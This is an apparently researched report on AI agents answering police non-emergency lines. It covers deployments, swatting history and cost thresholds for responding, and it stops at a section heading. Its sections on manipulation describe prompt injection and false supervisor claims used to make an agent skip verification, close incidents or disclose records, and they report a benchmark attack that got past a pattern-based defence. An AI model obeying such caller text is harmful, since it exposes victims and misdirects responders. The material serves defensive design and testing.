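# How AI agents that take requests from the public can resist false reports and prompt injection

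## What public intake agents do and how callers can attack them

An intake agent is an AI system that takes requests from the public and answers, records, routes or acts on them. Police forces and cities now use these agents on their non-emergency telephone lines, where people report stolen bicycles, ask about office hours or check on a case. Emergency communications centres, which answer emergency calls and send responders, often answer these lines too. Their trained call-takers commonly handle both kinds of call, so a call-taker who is explaining how to apply for a permit is not free for the next emergency. Police forces give this as a main reason for adopting the agents.

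People in the United States make more than 240 million calls a year to 911, the North American emergency number, according to Roth (2026) in *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call*. Non-emergency calls make up about half of the calls received by the centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, where AI tools now help to sort them. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 4 December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The share of centres where a machine talks to callers is presumably much smaller, since "AI" includes transcription and translation, and a centre can evaluate a product without buying it.

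Anyone can call these lines, so an agent that answers every call will also receive false reports. Some callers lie to send police to someone else's home or to keep police away from their own.

### One call from ringing to outcome

A resident might find her car window smashed in the morning and call the police non-emergency number. The agent answers immediately and asks what happened. Speech recognition software first turns her answer into text. Human call-takers already use this technology. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes live transcription tools that pick out emergency keywords and show the call-taker a written alert. With an agent, every later step relies on the transcript, so if the software mishears a street name, the agent gets the wrong location.

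The text then goes to a language model, a program that can hold a conversation because it has been trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any material that other software has looked up, all as one stretch of text. It then writes a continuation, which may be a question to the caller. Earlier telephone systems matched keywords instead, and the San Diego County Sheriff's Office had one that mistook "fireworks" for "fire", according to Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, a vendor's account of its own replacement product. A language model takes in the whole sentence and should make fewer mistakes of that kind, but it also gives the caller's wording far more influence over what happens next.

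The agent chooses its questions according to the type of incident it thinks the caller is reporting. *Auto311* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built from 11,796 recorded non-emergency calls in Nashville. While the caller was still talking, the system predicted the incident type, chose the matching report form, filled in what the caller had already mentioned and asked for the rest. Its average F1 score for predicting the type was 92.54%. F1 falls both when a system puts calls under the wrong type and when it misses calls that belong to a type. Because the prediction depends on the caller's words, a caller who knows which words belong to which type has some control over the form, the questions and the urgency. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (August 2026) describes a router for calls to 101, the police non-emergency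 number, that adds a check at this point. The system tells callers how it has understood their reason for ringing, and they must accept or reject it. This catches honest misunderstandings but doesn't stop liars, who will accept the system's account of their false report.

So far the model has only produced text. To do anything else, it needs a tool call, which is a request to outside software to do something such as create an incident or look up a record. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and ordinary software reads it, carries it out and returns the result as more text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in this way over several steps to reach a goal. For the smashed window, the tool may be harmless. Phoenix Police Department's *AI-Powered Call Triage Coming to Phoenix PD Non-Emergency Line* (2025) gives nearly the same example, in which the system texts a resident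 a link if she can report a vehicle break-in online.

Other tools can hurt people. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026), a set of test scenarios for public safety agents, gives agents six simulated tools, which send a public alert, dispatch a unit, query a citizen's record, update the incident log, search past incidents and hand over to a human. A consequential action is a tool call that can send responders, change priority, close a report, disclose personal data or spend money. The first three tools qualify, and so does updating the log when the update marks an incident as resolved.

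If a request needs more than a link, a person or an agent must create an incident record, the entry in the centre's dispatch software that responders work from. Roth watched a call analyst in Dallas verify a location, type in the critical details and hand the incident to dispatch within seconds. The officers who respond usually haven't heard any of the call. In Phoenix, when a call needs an officer, the agent still passes it to a human operator, who creates the record.

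The last step for many calls is that transfer. Halton Regional Police Service's *SARA AI*, which describes the agent on the Ontario service's non-emergency line, lists five triggers for it: the situation becomes an emergency, the system does not understand the caller, the caller needs an interpreter, the system finds "unusual activity or discrepancies", or it cannot meet the caller's needs. Only the fourth relates to deception, and Halton does not explain what counts as unusual. Callers can also ask for a person in Phoenix, according to the City of Phoenix's *Vice Mayor Ann O'Brien leads charge to modernize public safety*, and in Peel, Halton's neighbour in Ontario, according to Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*.

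Bobbi is a text-chat agent that Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary run in England. When it transfers a chat to a human operator, it sends a full transcript and an AI-written summary, according to its vendor, Salesforce. If a false story gets past the agent, the operator sees it in the transcript and again in the summary, where it reads like a tidy case note. The operator can check the summary against the transcript if there is time to read it.

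### What police forces and cities have deployed

The services below were all using agents by 2026. Their figures measure different things, and two of the three shares in the table come from the companies that sell the systems.

| Service | Non-emergency volume | Share finished without a person | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego County Sheriff | 250,000 to 400,000 calls a year, depending on the account | 71% "deflected" | Vendor: Motorola Solutions |
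| Halton, Ontario | More than 160,000 calls a year; the agent has taken over 41,000 since October 2025 | Just over 14% | Police: Halton Regional Police Service |
| Peel, Ontario | More than 273,000 calls in 2025 | None given | Police: Peel Regional Police |
| Phoenix, Arizona | More than 605,000 calls in the year before launch | None given | City reports fewer calls instead |
| Thames Valley and Hampshire ("Bobbi") | About 200 text conversations a day | 45% | Vendor: Salesforce |

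The gap between San Diego and Halton is striking because they use the same technology. Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* names the supplier as Hyper, which also supplies Halton and is now part of Motorola Solutions. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the types of calls and how they are counted. San Diego's agent finishes calls from people who wanted another agency by giving them the right number. It also finishes calls from people asking who is in jail, which turned out to be one of the most common reasons for calling. Halton counts calls that AI "handled entirely". Accounts of the San Diego deployment also conflict. Motorola Solutions gives two figures for yearly calls, 350,000 and 250,000, and describes a five-week deployment that went live around the clock in February 2026. Government Technology reports up to 400,000 calls,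 a year of onboarding and testing, and a start on 6 March. The 71% figure is therefore not a sound basis for planning staffing.

The volume figure for Phoenix comes from Phoenix New Times, and the City of Phoenix's *Phoenix PD honored with national innovation award* credits the agent with a 17% fall in non-emergency calls within two months. Sparks, Nevada, falls between the extremes. Its agent answered a quarter of non-emergency calls in its first two weeks, about 1,500 calls totaling 50 hours, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. The calls averaged two minutes, which fits simple questions better than crime reports. Bobbi has 200 conversations a day, far fewer than the roughly 400,000 calls a year, or 1,100 a day, that the two English forces used to get from people asking for an update on a case.

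Nearly all of these services have people answer the emergency line. A spokesperson for the San Diego centre told Government Technology that the system "doesn't touch 911 at all", and Halton and Peel give the same assurance. The director of the Salt Lake Valley centre also gives it in KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. That centre takes about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year and had scheduled its agent for 4 December 2026. The UK's 101 router does not change the 999 emergency system.

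The clearest exception is Seoul, where an agent answers calls to 119, the South Korean number for fire and ambulance, when a surge fills the lines. The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the agent can take 240 calls at once. In its first four months in 2025, it received 11,434 reports and classed 2,250 of them, about a fifth, as urgent, and those went to human staff first. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes a much narrower tool in New Orleans, which screens some duplicate calls about car crashes when no call-taker is free.

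Emergencies also arrive on non-emergency lines, so keeping agents off the emergency line protects less than it seems to. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old whose father was making threats at home and who could not risk being overheard on the telephone. He messaged Bobbi, which offered him a live chat with an operator, and the operator sent police. Every agent of this kind needs a way to pass emergencies to an operator, but callers can also use it to make false reports.

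These agents still have modest powers. Bobbi cannot file a report or dispatch an officer, and it answers only from 91 approved articles. San Diego's agent can do more, because it can move a caller up the queue based on what the caller describes. That is already a consequential action, and so is ending a call without involving a person when the caller needed one.

### Deceiving the agent and instructing it

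A caller can manipulate an agent in two ways, and builders who run them together tend to defend against only one.

The older way to attack an intake agent is the false report, a request that gives an untrue account of events. Call-takers have faced this problem for as long as they have answered telephones. For example, a caller may say that a neighbour is waving a gun when there is no gun. The agent may then follow all of its operator's instructions, ask every question on the form, class the call as urgent and pass it on, without any fault in the software. A caller can also make a false report without lying. Someone who has received a convincing but false message about a kidnapped relative will report it with real fear.

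Prompt injection is a newer attack, specific to language models, in which input is written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It can work because the model receives the operator's rules and the caller's words as a single stretch of text, as described above, and nothing in that format forces the model to obey only the rules. The injection is direct when the user supplies it in conversation, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an attached document or the result of a tool call. Yusuf and colleagues include both in their threat model, the list of what an attacker can do. They assume that the agent and its system prompt are trustworthy, but that an attacker may control call transcripts, incident reports and what one of the tools returns.

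False reports raise a problem of evidence and prompt injection one of authority, so builders need separate defences for them and testers need separate tests. An agent that never took a caller's words as instructions would still file the report of the invented gun, correctly recorded as the caller's statement but false. Even if the agent could also check every factual claim without error, that checking wouldn't catch an injected instruction to skip the check or mark an open incident as closed, because such an instruction makes no factual claim.

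Some attacks combine the two. A caller may claim to be a supervisor and ask the agent to skip verification, which Yusuf and colleagues class separately as "over-trust exploitation". If supervisors have no special powers over the public line, the agent can ignore the claim whether or not it is true. But if the operator's rules let supervisors override the process, the attack becomes a false report about who is speaking, and a filter for injected commands may miss it. Something similar happened in the SentryBench tests, where one defence sent consequential actions to a human whenever incoming text matched a list of suspicious patterns. The only attack that succeeded against it was a false claim of authority that matched none of them. The wording had been chosen to avoid those patterns, so the case illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how common it is.

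### What attackers want and whom they harm

Either kind of manipulation can serve most of the aims below.

| Attacker's aim | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger an unwarranted response | A caller invents a shooting at a former partner's address | The people at the address, the officers sent there, and anyone else who needed those officers |
| Suppress or delay a real response | An abuser contacts the agent to have a victim's report marked as a mistake | The victim |
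| Gain priority or money | A caller adds an imaginary intruder to a break-in, or claims a city payment for damage that never happened | The callers who now wait longer, or the taxpayers |
| Obtain another person's records | A stalker poses as the complainant and asks for an update on the case | The person in the record |
| Exhaust capacity | Someone floods the line with automated calls | Everyone who is waiting, and the call-takers |

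An unwarranted response means acting on a false report, or acting with more force than the facts justify. Its extreme form is swatting, in which someone falsely reports violence to send armed police to a chosen place. The attack in the second row causes a missed emergency, which is a failure to act in time on a real need. Preventing one error can cause the other, because an agent that doubts every caller to avoid false alerts will miss real emergencies even when no one attacks it. Yusuf and colleagues built their benchmark around this tradeoff. The attacker tries to suppress a response in 38 scenarios, cause a false alert in 30 and gain access to records in 24.

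Their scenarios do not cover money or capacity, so those risks have to be inferred from how the lines work. Before San Diego had its agent, a person reporting a car break-in might wait behind 10 to 14 others with routine questions. The agent can now move that person up the queue based on what they say, which gives callers a reason to exaggerate. On capacity, the UK government already complains of "huge levels of misdirected, nuisance and prank calls" on 101. An agent that answers hundreds of calls at once removes the wait for an answer, but not the wait for a person. In Halton, about 86% of the calls the agent answers still need a person at some point, so a flood of calls could tie up the staff the agent was meant to relieve.

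In the first, second and fourth rows, the person who suffers most has usually never spoken to the agent. The family in the invented shooting report cannot correct the address or say that nobody there has a gun, and the stalker's target does not know that anyone asked. The conversation may look like good service. Bobbi scores 4.6 out of 5 for customer satisfaction, but user ratings will not reveal the harm either, because a caller who lied successfully has good reason to be satisfied.

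## What swatting shows about deceiving emergency services

Swatters deceived human call-takers long before any police force used an AI agent to answer the phone. Court files, police records and the hoaxers' own recordings cover more than twenty years of these calls, and often show what the caller claimed, what the call-taker did and what the officers found. Several of the hoax calls came in on city or police lines other than 911, the kind that AI agents now answer.

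### The party-line hackers

The FBI's *Don't Make the Call* (2008) describes five telephone hackers who found their victims on party lines, which strangers dialled into to chat. Between 2002 and 2006, the five called 911 in more than 60 cities. They took victims' personal details from telephone companies' computers and used spoofing, which shows a false number for the caller, to make their calls seem to come from the victims. An FBI official in Dallas said their motive was "bragging rights and ego" rather than money.

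Matthew Weigman, a blind teenager from Massachusetts, belonged to the same circle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty in Swatting Conspiracy Case* (2009) recounts one of the group's calls, made in June 2006 about a house in Alvarado, Texas. The caller posed as the father of a woman who used the party lines. He told the dispatcher that he had shot members of his family, was holding hostages and had an AK-47, and he demanded $50,000. The dispatcher's screen showed the father's own number, so the only fact the dispatcher could check there supported the lie. In October a member of the group told police in Fort Worth nearly the same story about the same man. A SWAT team responded both times, according to the department's *Last Defendant Sentenced in Swatting Conspiracy* (2009).

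Weigman also deceived telephone company staff. He made more than 50 calls to one Verizon office in three months of 2006, and he and his associates posed as employees to get customers' details and change their service.

None of these hoaxes killed anyone, but the FBI also described one from 2007 that nearly did. A 19-year-old in Washington State pretended to be calling from a California couple's home and said he had just murdered someone. The husband heard a noise, picked up a kitchen knife and went outside, where a SWAT team aimed rifles at him. The officers did not fire, but until then the hoax had worked as the caller intended.

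### The Wichita call

In December 2017 Casey Viner, a gamer in Ohio, fell out with another player, Shane Gaskill, over *Call of Duty*. He asked Tyler Barriss, a serial swatter in Los Angeles, to swat Gaskill. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, Gaskill noticed Barriss stalking him online, dared him to go ahead and gave him his former address in Wichita, Kansas. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote instead in *Finch v. Rapp* (2022) that none of the players lived in Wichita. In both accounts, Andrew Finch, who lived at the address, had nothing to do with any of the three men.

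Barriss first reached a city service officer, not 911. At 6:10 p.m. on 28 December, he told the officer that his mother had struck his father with a gun. The officer tried several times to transfer him to 911, but the call kept dropping. Barriss then gave a telephone number, which the officer passed to the county's dispatchers, and one of them contacted him at 6:18. This time he claimed to have shot his father in the head. He said he was keeping his mother and brother in a closet with a gun pointed at them, and he threatened to burn the house down and kill himself.

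Barriss had supplied the number himself, so reaching him on it proved very little. His story had also changed within eight minutes from a blow with a gun to a killing. Nothing in the Tenth Circuit's account suggests that anyone compared the two versions, though the change alone would not have proved a hoax, since frightened people give muddled accounts and violent situations do get worse. An agent that hands a call over should keep the caller's first version next to the latest one, with the time of each, because a summary tends to keep only the latest.

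The officers who surrounded the house in the dark knew only what the dispatcher had sent them. Based on movement in an upstairs window, one officer told another, Justin Rapp, that someone inside was performing CPR. Finch was at home with his mother, sister, niece and two family friends. When he stepped onto the front porch, officers on two sides shouted different commands at him, and none identified themselves as police. About ten seconds later, Rapp shot him in the chest from roughly forty yards away. Finch was unarmed and died within minutes.

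Rapp testified that he thought he had seen a gun. The appeals court let the family's excessive-force claim proceed because a jury could find that Rapp had seen Finch's empty hands. Wichita later settled for $5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Wichita, Kansas Settles Fatal SWAT Shooting Suit for $5M* (2023). Prosecutors did not charge Rapp, who became a detective. The Week (2024) reported that at least two innocent people had died because of swatting, one shot by officers and another from a heart attack.

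The false report passed from Barriss to the service officer, then to the dispatcher and then to the police. It probably became more believable because the dispatcher and the police each heard it from a colleague. The CPR remark shows how that belief can affect the way people interpret later evidence, as an officer who expected a wounded man inside took movement at a window as a sign of one.

### Hoaxes in bulk and for sale

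Barriss made his calls one at a time and pleaded guilty to dozens of them, but later hoaxers worked faster. NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* (2022) used local reports to count 182 schools in 28 states that received false threats between 13 September and 21 October 2022. At one, in Chillicothe, Ohio, officers ran through the hallways with guns drawn, looking for someone who had supposedly injured 24 students.

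NPR also obtained the call records of a number behind a series of bomb hoaxes that spring. It was a VoIP number, which worked over the internet and had no fixed location. The number made or received 437 calls over 40 days, all on ten of those days. On the three busiest days the user dialled for six to eight hours and reached 125 places, sometimes hanging up and calling the next one within four seconds. On 21 April the calls went to 80 places in Louisiana, Arizona and New Mexico. The campaign is obvious from the call log, but an office that answered one of those calls heard only a man reporting a suspicious backpack.

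The sheriff's office in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, traced the account to internet addresses in Ethiopia but couldn't take the case any further. The caller may have been elsewhere, because criminals sell access to hacked Ethiopian connections. The evidence that the same person made the autumn calls is even weaker and rests mostly on a similar voice, accent and story. The telephone provider eventually blocked all of Ethiopia. An NPR reporter got a new number from the same provider in less than a minute, so blocking a number after a hoax is only a minor inconvenience to the hoaxer.

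By early 2023 someone using the name Torswats was selling hoaxes on the messaging app Telegram, charging $75 to close a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house. Vice examined 35 recordings that Torswats had posted and found that all but two appeared to use a synthesized voice, which could answer an operator's questions in close to real time. Vice could not tell what software had produced it. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that calls threatening a high school there had used an automated or synthesized voice. The school had gone into lockdown. Even a call-taker who recognised the voice as artificial could not have dismissed the threat, because a real bomber might disguise his voice too.

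Torswats was Alan Filion, a Californian who was 17 when prosecutors filed the charges in *United States v. Filion* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). He made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. In one, he called a Texas police department's dispatch number and impersonated a senior federal law enforcement officer. He gave the officer's real home address, said he had killed the officer's mother and threatened to kill any police who came, so anyone sent there would have expected gunfire.

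Selling calls also split the work among different people. In Dubuque, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old who had allegedly ordered the threats. SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) recounts that Callum Dare, an administrator of the harassment site Doxbin, made no hoax calls himself but edited together footage of police responses to encourage other people to make them. The armed response entertains the people who watch such footage, so an emergency call centre that sends a quieter response gives them less to watch.

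Universities became a common target in 2025. On 21 August, an alert about a gunman interrupted a mass for new students at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, and the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga had a similar hoax the same day (Tuquero, 2025). A group called Purgatory hit ten major universities at once that year, according to the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group run by Motorola Solutions. The claim rests on an intelligence assessment that called Purgatory "very likely" responsible, not on a conviction. The report also describes coordinated threats that emptied several campuses in early 2026 and hoax calls that closed or evacuated zoos that spring, but it doesn't identify who was responsible for either.

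The FBI has seen swatters shift from targeting private individuals towards schools, hospitals, government offices and other public buildings, though the Public Safety Threat Alliance still lists private homes as the most frequent targets. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) reports that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices or sound effects. In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb.

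A false emergency can also come from an honest caller. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who called 911 after someone using her mother's number told her that her mother was being held at gunpoint. A voice in the background sounded like her mother's. Police tracked the phone and pulled over a car before they learned it was a scam. Checking the woman's identity, location or sincerity would have found nothing wrong.

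### What the hoaxes have in common

Nearly all of these callers were anonymous and far away. Barriss was in Los Angeles, Weigman's group was scattered across several states, and the spring 2022 calls were traced to Ethiopia. Distance protects the caller, but a 911 call normally goes to a centre near him, so someone who wants to send police to a house in another state may have to ring an ordinary number there. The FBI notes that a report of an emergency on a non-emergency line may come from an internet caller who cannot dial 911 directly. In Wichita the first call reached a city service officer, and Filion used a police department's dispatch number in Texas. A hoax call to a school in Twin Falls, Idaho, also came in on the non-emergency line, a police lieutenant said in a WUWM broadcast (2023). An operator who assumes that swatting happens only on 911 lines will therefore leave the agent unprepared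 for the calls it is likely to get.

Swatting callers report a killing in progress, hostages or a bomb because a delayed response could be disastrous if the report were true. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, call-takers must treat every report as valid until they have definite proof of a hoax, and this pressure pushes them towards sending a rapid tactical response. An AI agent instructed to escalate every threat to life works under the same rule. Its operator cannot simply tell it to be more sceptical, because most people who report a shooting are not lying.

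Personal details make the story convincing, because a caller who knows the names of a family or the layout of a house sounds as if he is there. Weigman's circle had to trick telephone companies to get such details. Today they are often public, and the FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* (2025) describes profiles built from online accounts and other open sources. But a hoax does not need many details, or even correct ones. Barriss had an out-of-date address and had never seen the house.

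A swatting caller can get police sent to an address only because the emergency call centre is obliged to respond. That obligation exists for good reasons, but it doesn't determine how many officers go, what the dispatcher tells them about the source of the report, or how they approach the door. In the Wichita case, the caller's story determined all of those choices.

### Where hoaxes have failed

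Some hoaxes did less harm than they might have, and they stopped at different points.

| Case | What limited the harm | When |
|---|---|---|
| High school in Hastings, Nebraska | The caller named a classroom and a teacher that did not exist, and dispatchers became suspicious | During the call |
| University of Washington | Several university offices worked together to establish that the threat was false | Soon after the report |
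| Home of a gaming company employee, 2026 | Deputies arrived and found nothing to support the caller's claim that he had shot his wife | At the house |
| Californian couple, 2007 | Officers did not shoot the man with the knife | At the house |
| High school in Twin Falls, Idaho | Police searched both floors three times | After the full response |

The earlier a hoax fails, the less it harms other people. No one had been shot in Twin Falls, but the hoaxer still got nearly everything he wanted. About 1,200 students hid in classrooms and bathrooms while armed officers searched, according to NPR (2023).

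In Hastings, mistakes in the personal details revealed that the call was a hoax. WUWM reported the same kind of mistake in a call about a school in Burley, Idaho. An agent with a current list of rooms and staff could check such details in seconds. A mismatch is useful evidence that a report is false, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is true, because a school's website may name every teacher. At the University of Washington, the evidence came from people the caller did not control. The university's police credited "multiple offices" with quickly finding out that the threat wasn't real.

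Someone had swatted the gaming employee before, and a department in another state received a similar call from the same number, the Public Safety Threat Alliance found. A warning on the address or a shared record of numbers might have alerted the deputies to a possible hoax. Neither would justify ignoring the call, since a past target of swatting can still have a real emergency.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often each safeguard succeeds, because a hoax that closes a school makes the news, while one that a call-taker spots in the first minute may appear only in the centre's log.

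### Why nobody knows how common swatting is

The Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, surveyed APCO members and industry contacts from 4 December 2025 to 30 January 2026, and 766 people chose to answer. Of these, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, including 68 who reported more than ten. Another 65 reported none, and 60 could not say because their centres did not or could not track such incidents.

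The survey shows that swatting is familiar across a large part of the profession, but it doesn't establish that 84% of American centres deal with it each year. People who have handled a hoax have more reason to fill in a survey about hoaxes. The Alliance often writes as if each response came from a different centre, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 professionals, so several may work at the same centre. Respondents also used their own definitions of swatting. Adding up the lowest number in each person's answer band gives more than 1,800 incidents, but colleagues may have counted the same ones. The survey's sponsor, Motorola Solutions, also has a commercial interest, since it sells call-handling products and the Alliance recommends that centres invest in them.

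Of 766 respondents, 549 named spoofing as a tactic, 466 named VoIP services and 262 named AI-generated voices. They could evidently give more than one answer. The figure for AI voices is the least certain because call-takers relied on what they heard, such as a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. They would have missed a good imitation, and they may have counted some people who were reading from a script.

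There is no official count to check the survey against. Agencies do not share a definition of swatting, and many record it under broad headings such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines". In the survey, 598 respondents said they report incidents to local investigators, but only 152 said they tell the FBI, and 277 said that no central body tracks their cases. More than a decade before the survey, Connecticut Public (2013) reported that the country had no national statistics on swatting.

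The available figures are estimates or partial counts of different things, so comparing them would not show a trend. NPR counted 182 schools from local reports over less than six weeks. The Alliance cites more than 850 verified calls about schools in the 2023–24 school year. UW Police mentions more than 250 colleges and 100 high schools in one year. Investigators have disagreed even about a single group they had caught. The FBI counted more than 100 victims of the party-line hackers, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ringleaders in "Swatting/Spoofing" Conspiracy Sentenced* (2008) put the number above 250. One prolific offender can also distort any total, as Filion did with 375 calls in about 17 months.

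### Laws, sentences and deterrence

US federal prosecutors have convicted swatters under several laws. Barriss pleaded guilty to 51 counts, including making a false report that resulted in a death. Weigman received a long sentence after pleading guilty to retaliating against a witness and to telephone and computer fraud. Prosecutors charged Filion with making interstate threats, which carried a maximum of five years per count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. In the Wichita case, Viner, who had tried to erase his messages to Barriss, admitted conspiracy and obstruction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* (2019).

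| Person | Part in the hoaxes | Federal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Rosoff, Jason Trowbridge and Chad Ward | Led the party-line group | 5 years each (2008) |
| Matthew Weigman | Hacked telephone systems, planned hoaxes and retaliated against an investigator | 11 years 3 months (2009) |
| Carlton Nalley | Helped Weigman | 9 years (2009) |
| Tyler Barriss | Made the Wichita call and dozens of others | 20 years (2019) |
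| Casey Viner | Asked for the Wichita call | 15 months (2019) |
| Shane Gaskill | Supplied the old address | 18 months, for wire fraud (2022) |
| Alan Filion | Made and sold hoax calls as Torswats | 4 years (2025) |

Courts have also ordered some offenders to pay restitution. Viner owed $2,500, and Guadalupe Martinez, a caller in the party-line group, owed $24,706.73 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Swatter" Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2008). In a later case, the Department reported that Jason Neff was ordered to pay $79,440. All three amounts are much smaller than Wichita's $5 million settlement.

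A bill in Congress aimed at swatting, the Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act, would extend the federal law on criminal hoaxes to false reports of crimes meant to draw an emergency response. It would allow up to 20 years in prison if someone is seriously hurt, according to the Office of Sen. Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on “Swatting” Crimes* (2025). PolicySoup's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* shows that the House version was introduced in January 2025 and has not moved past the Judiciary Committee. A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Swatting Registry Best Practices Act of 2025* (2026), would have the Attorney General issue guidance within a year of becoming law on swatting registries, which let people who expect to be targeted warn the emergency services in advance.

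It is unclear whether punishment deters swatters, because there is no reliable count to show whether hoaxes became rarer after a well-publicised sentence. The individual histories are discouraging. When Barriss was sentenced to 20 years in March 2019, the prosecutor hoped the sentence would "put an end to" swatting, but Filion began in 2020 or early 2021, according to his own posts. Weigman knew from December 2006 that the FBI was investigating him, yet in 2008 he went to a Verizon investigator's home to frighten him. However, court files would not include anyone who was deterred from swatting.

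Punishment also tends to come late. The FBI told South Wales Police about Dare in 2019, but he was not sentenced to prison until 2026. Investigators found Filion's Telegram account in October 2022, according to *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*, and police arrested him 15 months later. NPR reported no arrest from the Ethiopian trail. An operator has to expect calls from people who believe, sometimes correctly, that nobody will catch them. Good records still make it more likely that someone will. Bossier Parish's investigation got as far as it did because the telephone provider handed over account details and connection logs. An agent can save the number, time and full recording of every call without extra work for staff.

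## Setting the cost of each error and the evidence each response needs

An agent that takes a report of a shooting rarely knows whether it is true. Someone may bleed to death if a real report gets no response, but a full armed response to a false one may terrify a family, leave other callers waiting or, as in Wichita, end with police killing someone. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how likely it must be that a report is true before anyone responds, and what kind of response to send at each level of doubt.

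### Why a probably false report can still need a response

Let p be the probability that the report is true, M the cost of a missed emergency and F the cost of an unwarranted response. If nobody goes, the expected cost (the average over many such calls) is pM, because harm follows only when the report was true. If responders go, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Responding is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

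p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 and F is 5, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 5/105, or just under 5%. Choosing these values means accepting up to twenty unwarranted responses to prevent one missed emergency.

Doctors have used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and F for H gives the formula above. The medical version also shows that M should include only the harm a response would prevent. M is small for a burglary that ended yesterday, even if it upset the victim badly, because sending a police car quickly cannot undo it.

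The threshold can also be very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy, for which they want near certainty. An intake agent needs similar certainty before it discloses someone's case file. If wrongly refusing the file does 1 unit of harm and giving it to a stalker does 100, the agent needs to be about 99% sure who is asking. Using the same "suspicion score" cut-off for every tool call would therefore be wrong for most of them.

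Because the threshold for grave reports is low, an agent should respond to some reports that are probably false. Take 1,000 reports of violence, each with a 10% chance of being true. An agent that refused every report it thought was probably false would refuse them all, including about 100 real emergencies, at a cost of 10,000. Responding to all of them would cost 4,500. Doubling F to 10 raises the threshold only to about 9%, still below 10%, so people who disagree about F can still agree that someone should go.

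Professional guidance also favors responding to doubtful calls. CISA's *911 PSAP Swatting Poster Template* (2024) repeats the rule that a call counts as legitimate until proven otherwise, and the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) says the old principle "when in doubt, send them out" is still valid.

### Sending responders with a warning

A graded response has several levels of action, so evidence can change how responders arrive as well as whether they go. The simplest version adds one option to the two above, in which the dispatcher sends responders but tells them that the report comes from a single caller and that nobody has confirmed it. They might then stop short of the house, watch it and try to contact the people inside. MEL Safety Institute's *Swatting Critical Training and Mitigation Considerations* (2025) recommends training officers to weigh immediate entry against contacting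 the occupants. Lexipol, which sells policies and training to police forces, describes a city whose swatting registry alerts the responding officers without slowing the response.

The warning can also do harm, because caution can delay help in a real emergency. We write m for the harm from that delay and f for the harm that remains when warned officers go to a false report. If m is 10 and f is 1, again purely for illustration, the expected costs are as follows.

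| Chance that the report is true | Nobody goes | Responders go with a warning | Full response | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Nobody goes |
| 3% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | Warning |
| 20% | 20.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | Warning |
| 60% | 60.0 | 6.4 | 2.0 | Full response |

With these numbers, the warned response is best when p is between about 1% and 29%. The lower limit is f/(f + M − m), and the upper limit is (F − f)/(F − f + m). At 3%, the two-way rule would send nobody, so adding the warned response gets help to some callers who would otherwise get none. It also cuts the cost of the 1,000 reports above from 4,500 to 1,900.

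The cautious option is worth having only if m/M + f/F is less than 1. The first fraction is the harm caution causes in a real emergency, as a share of the harm of missing that emergency. The second is the harm that remains when the response is unwarranted but cautious, as a share of the harm it would do without the caution. Here the sum is 0.3. If officers ignored the warning, f would equal F, so the sum would be at least 1 and the option would be useless.

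### How a dispatcher's words affect what officers see

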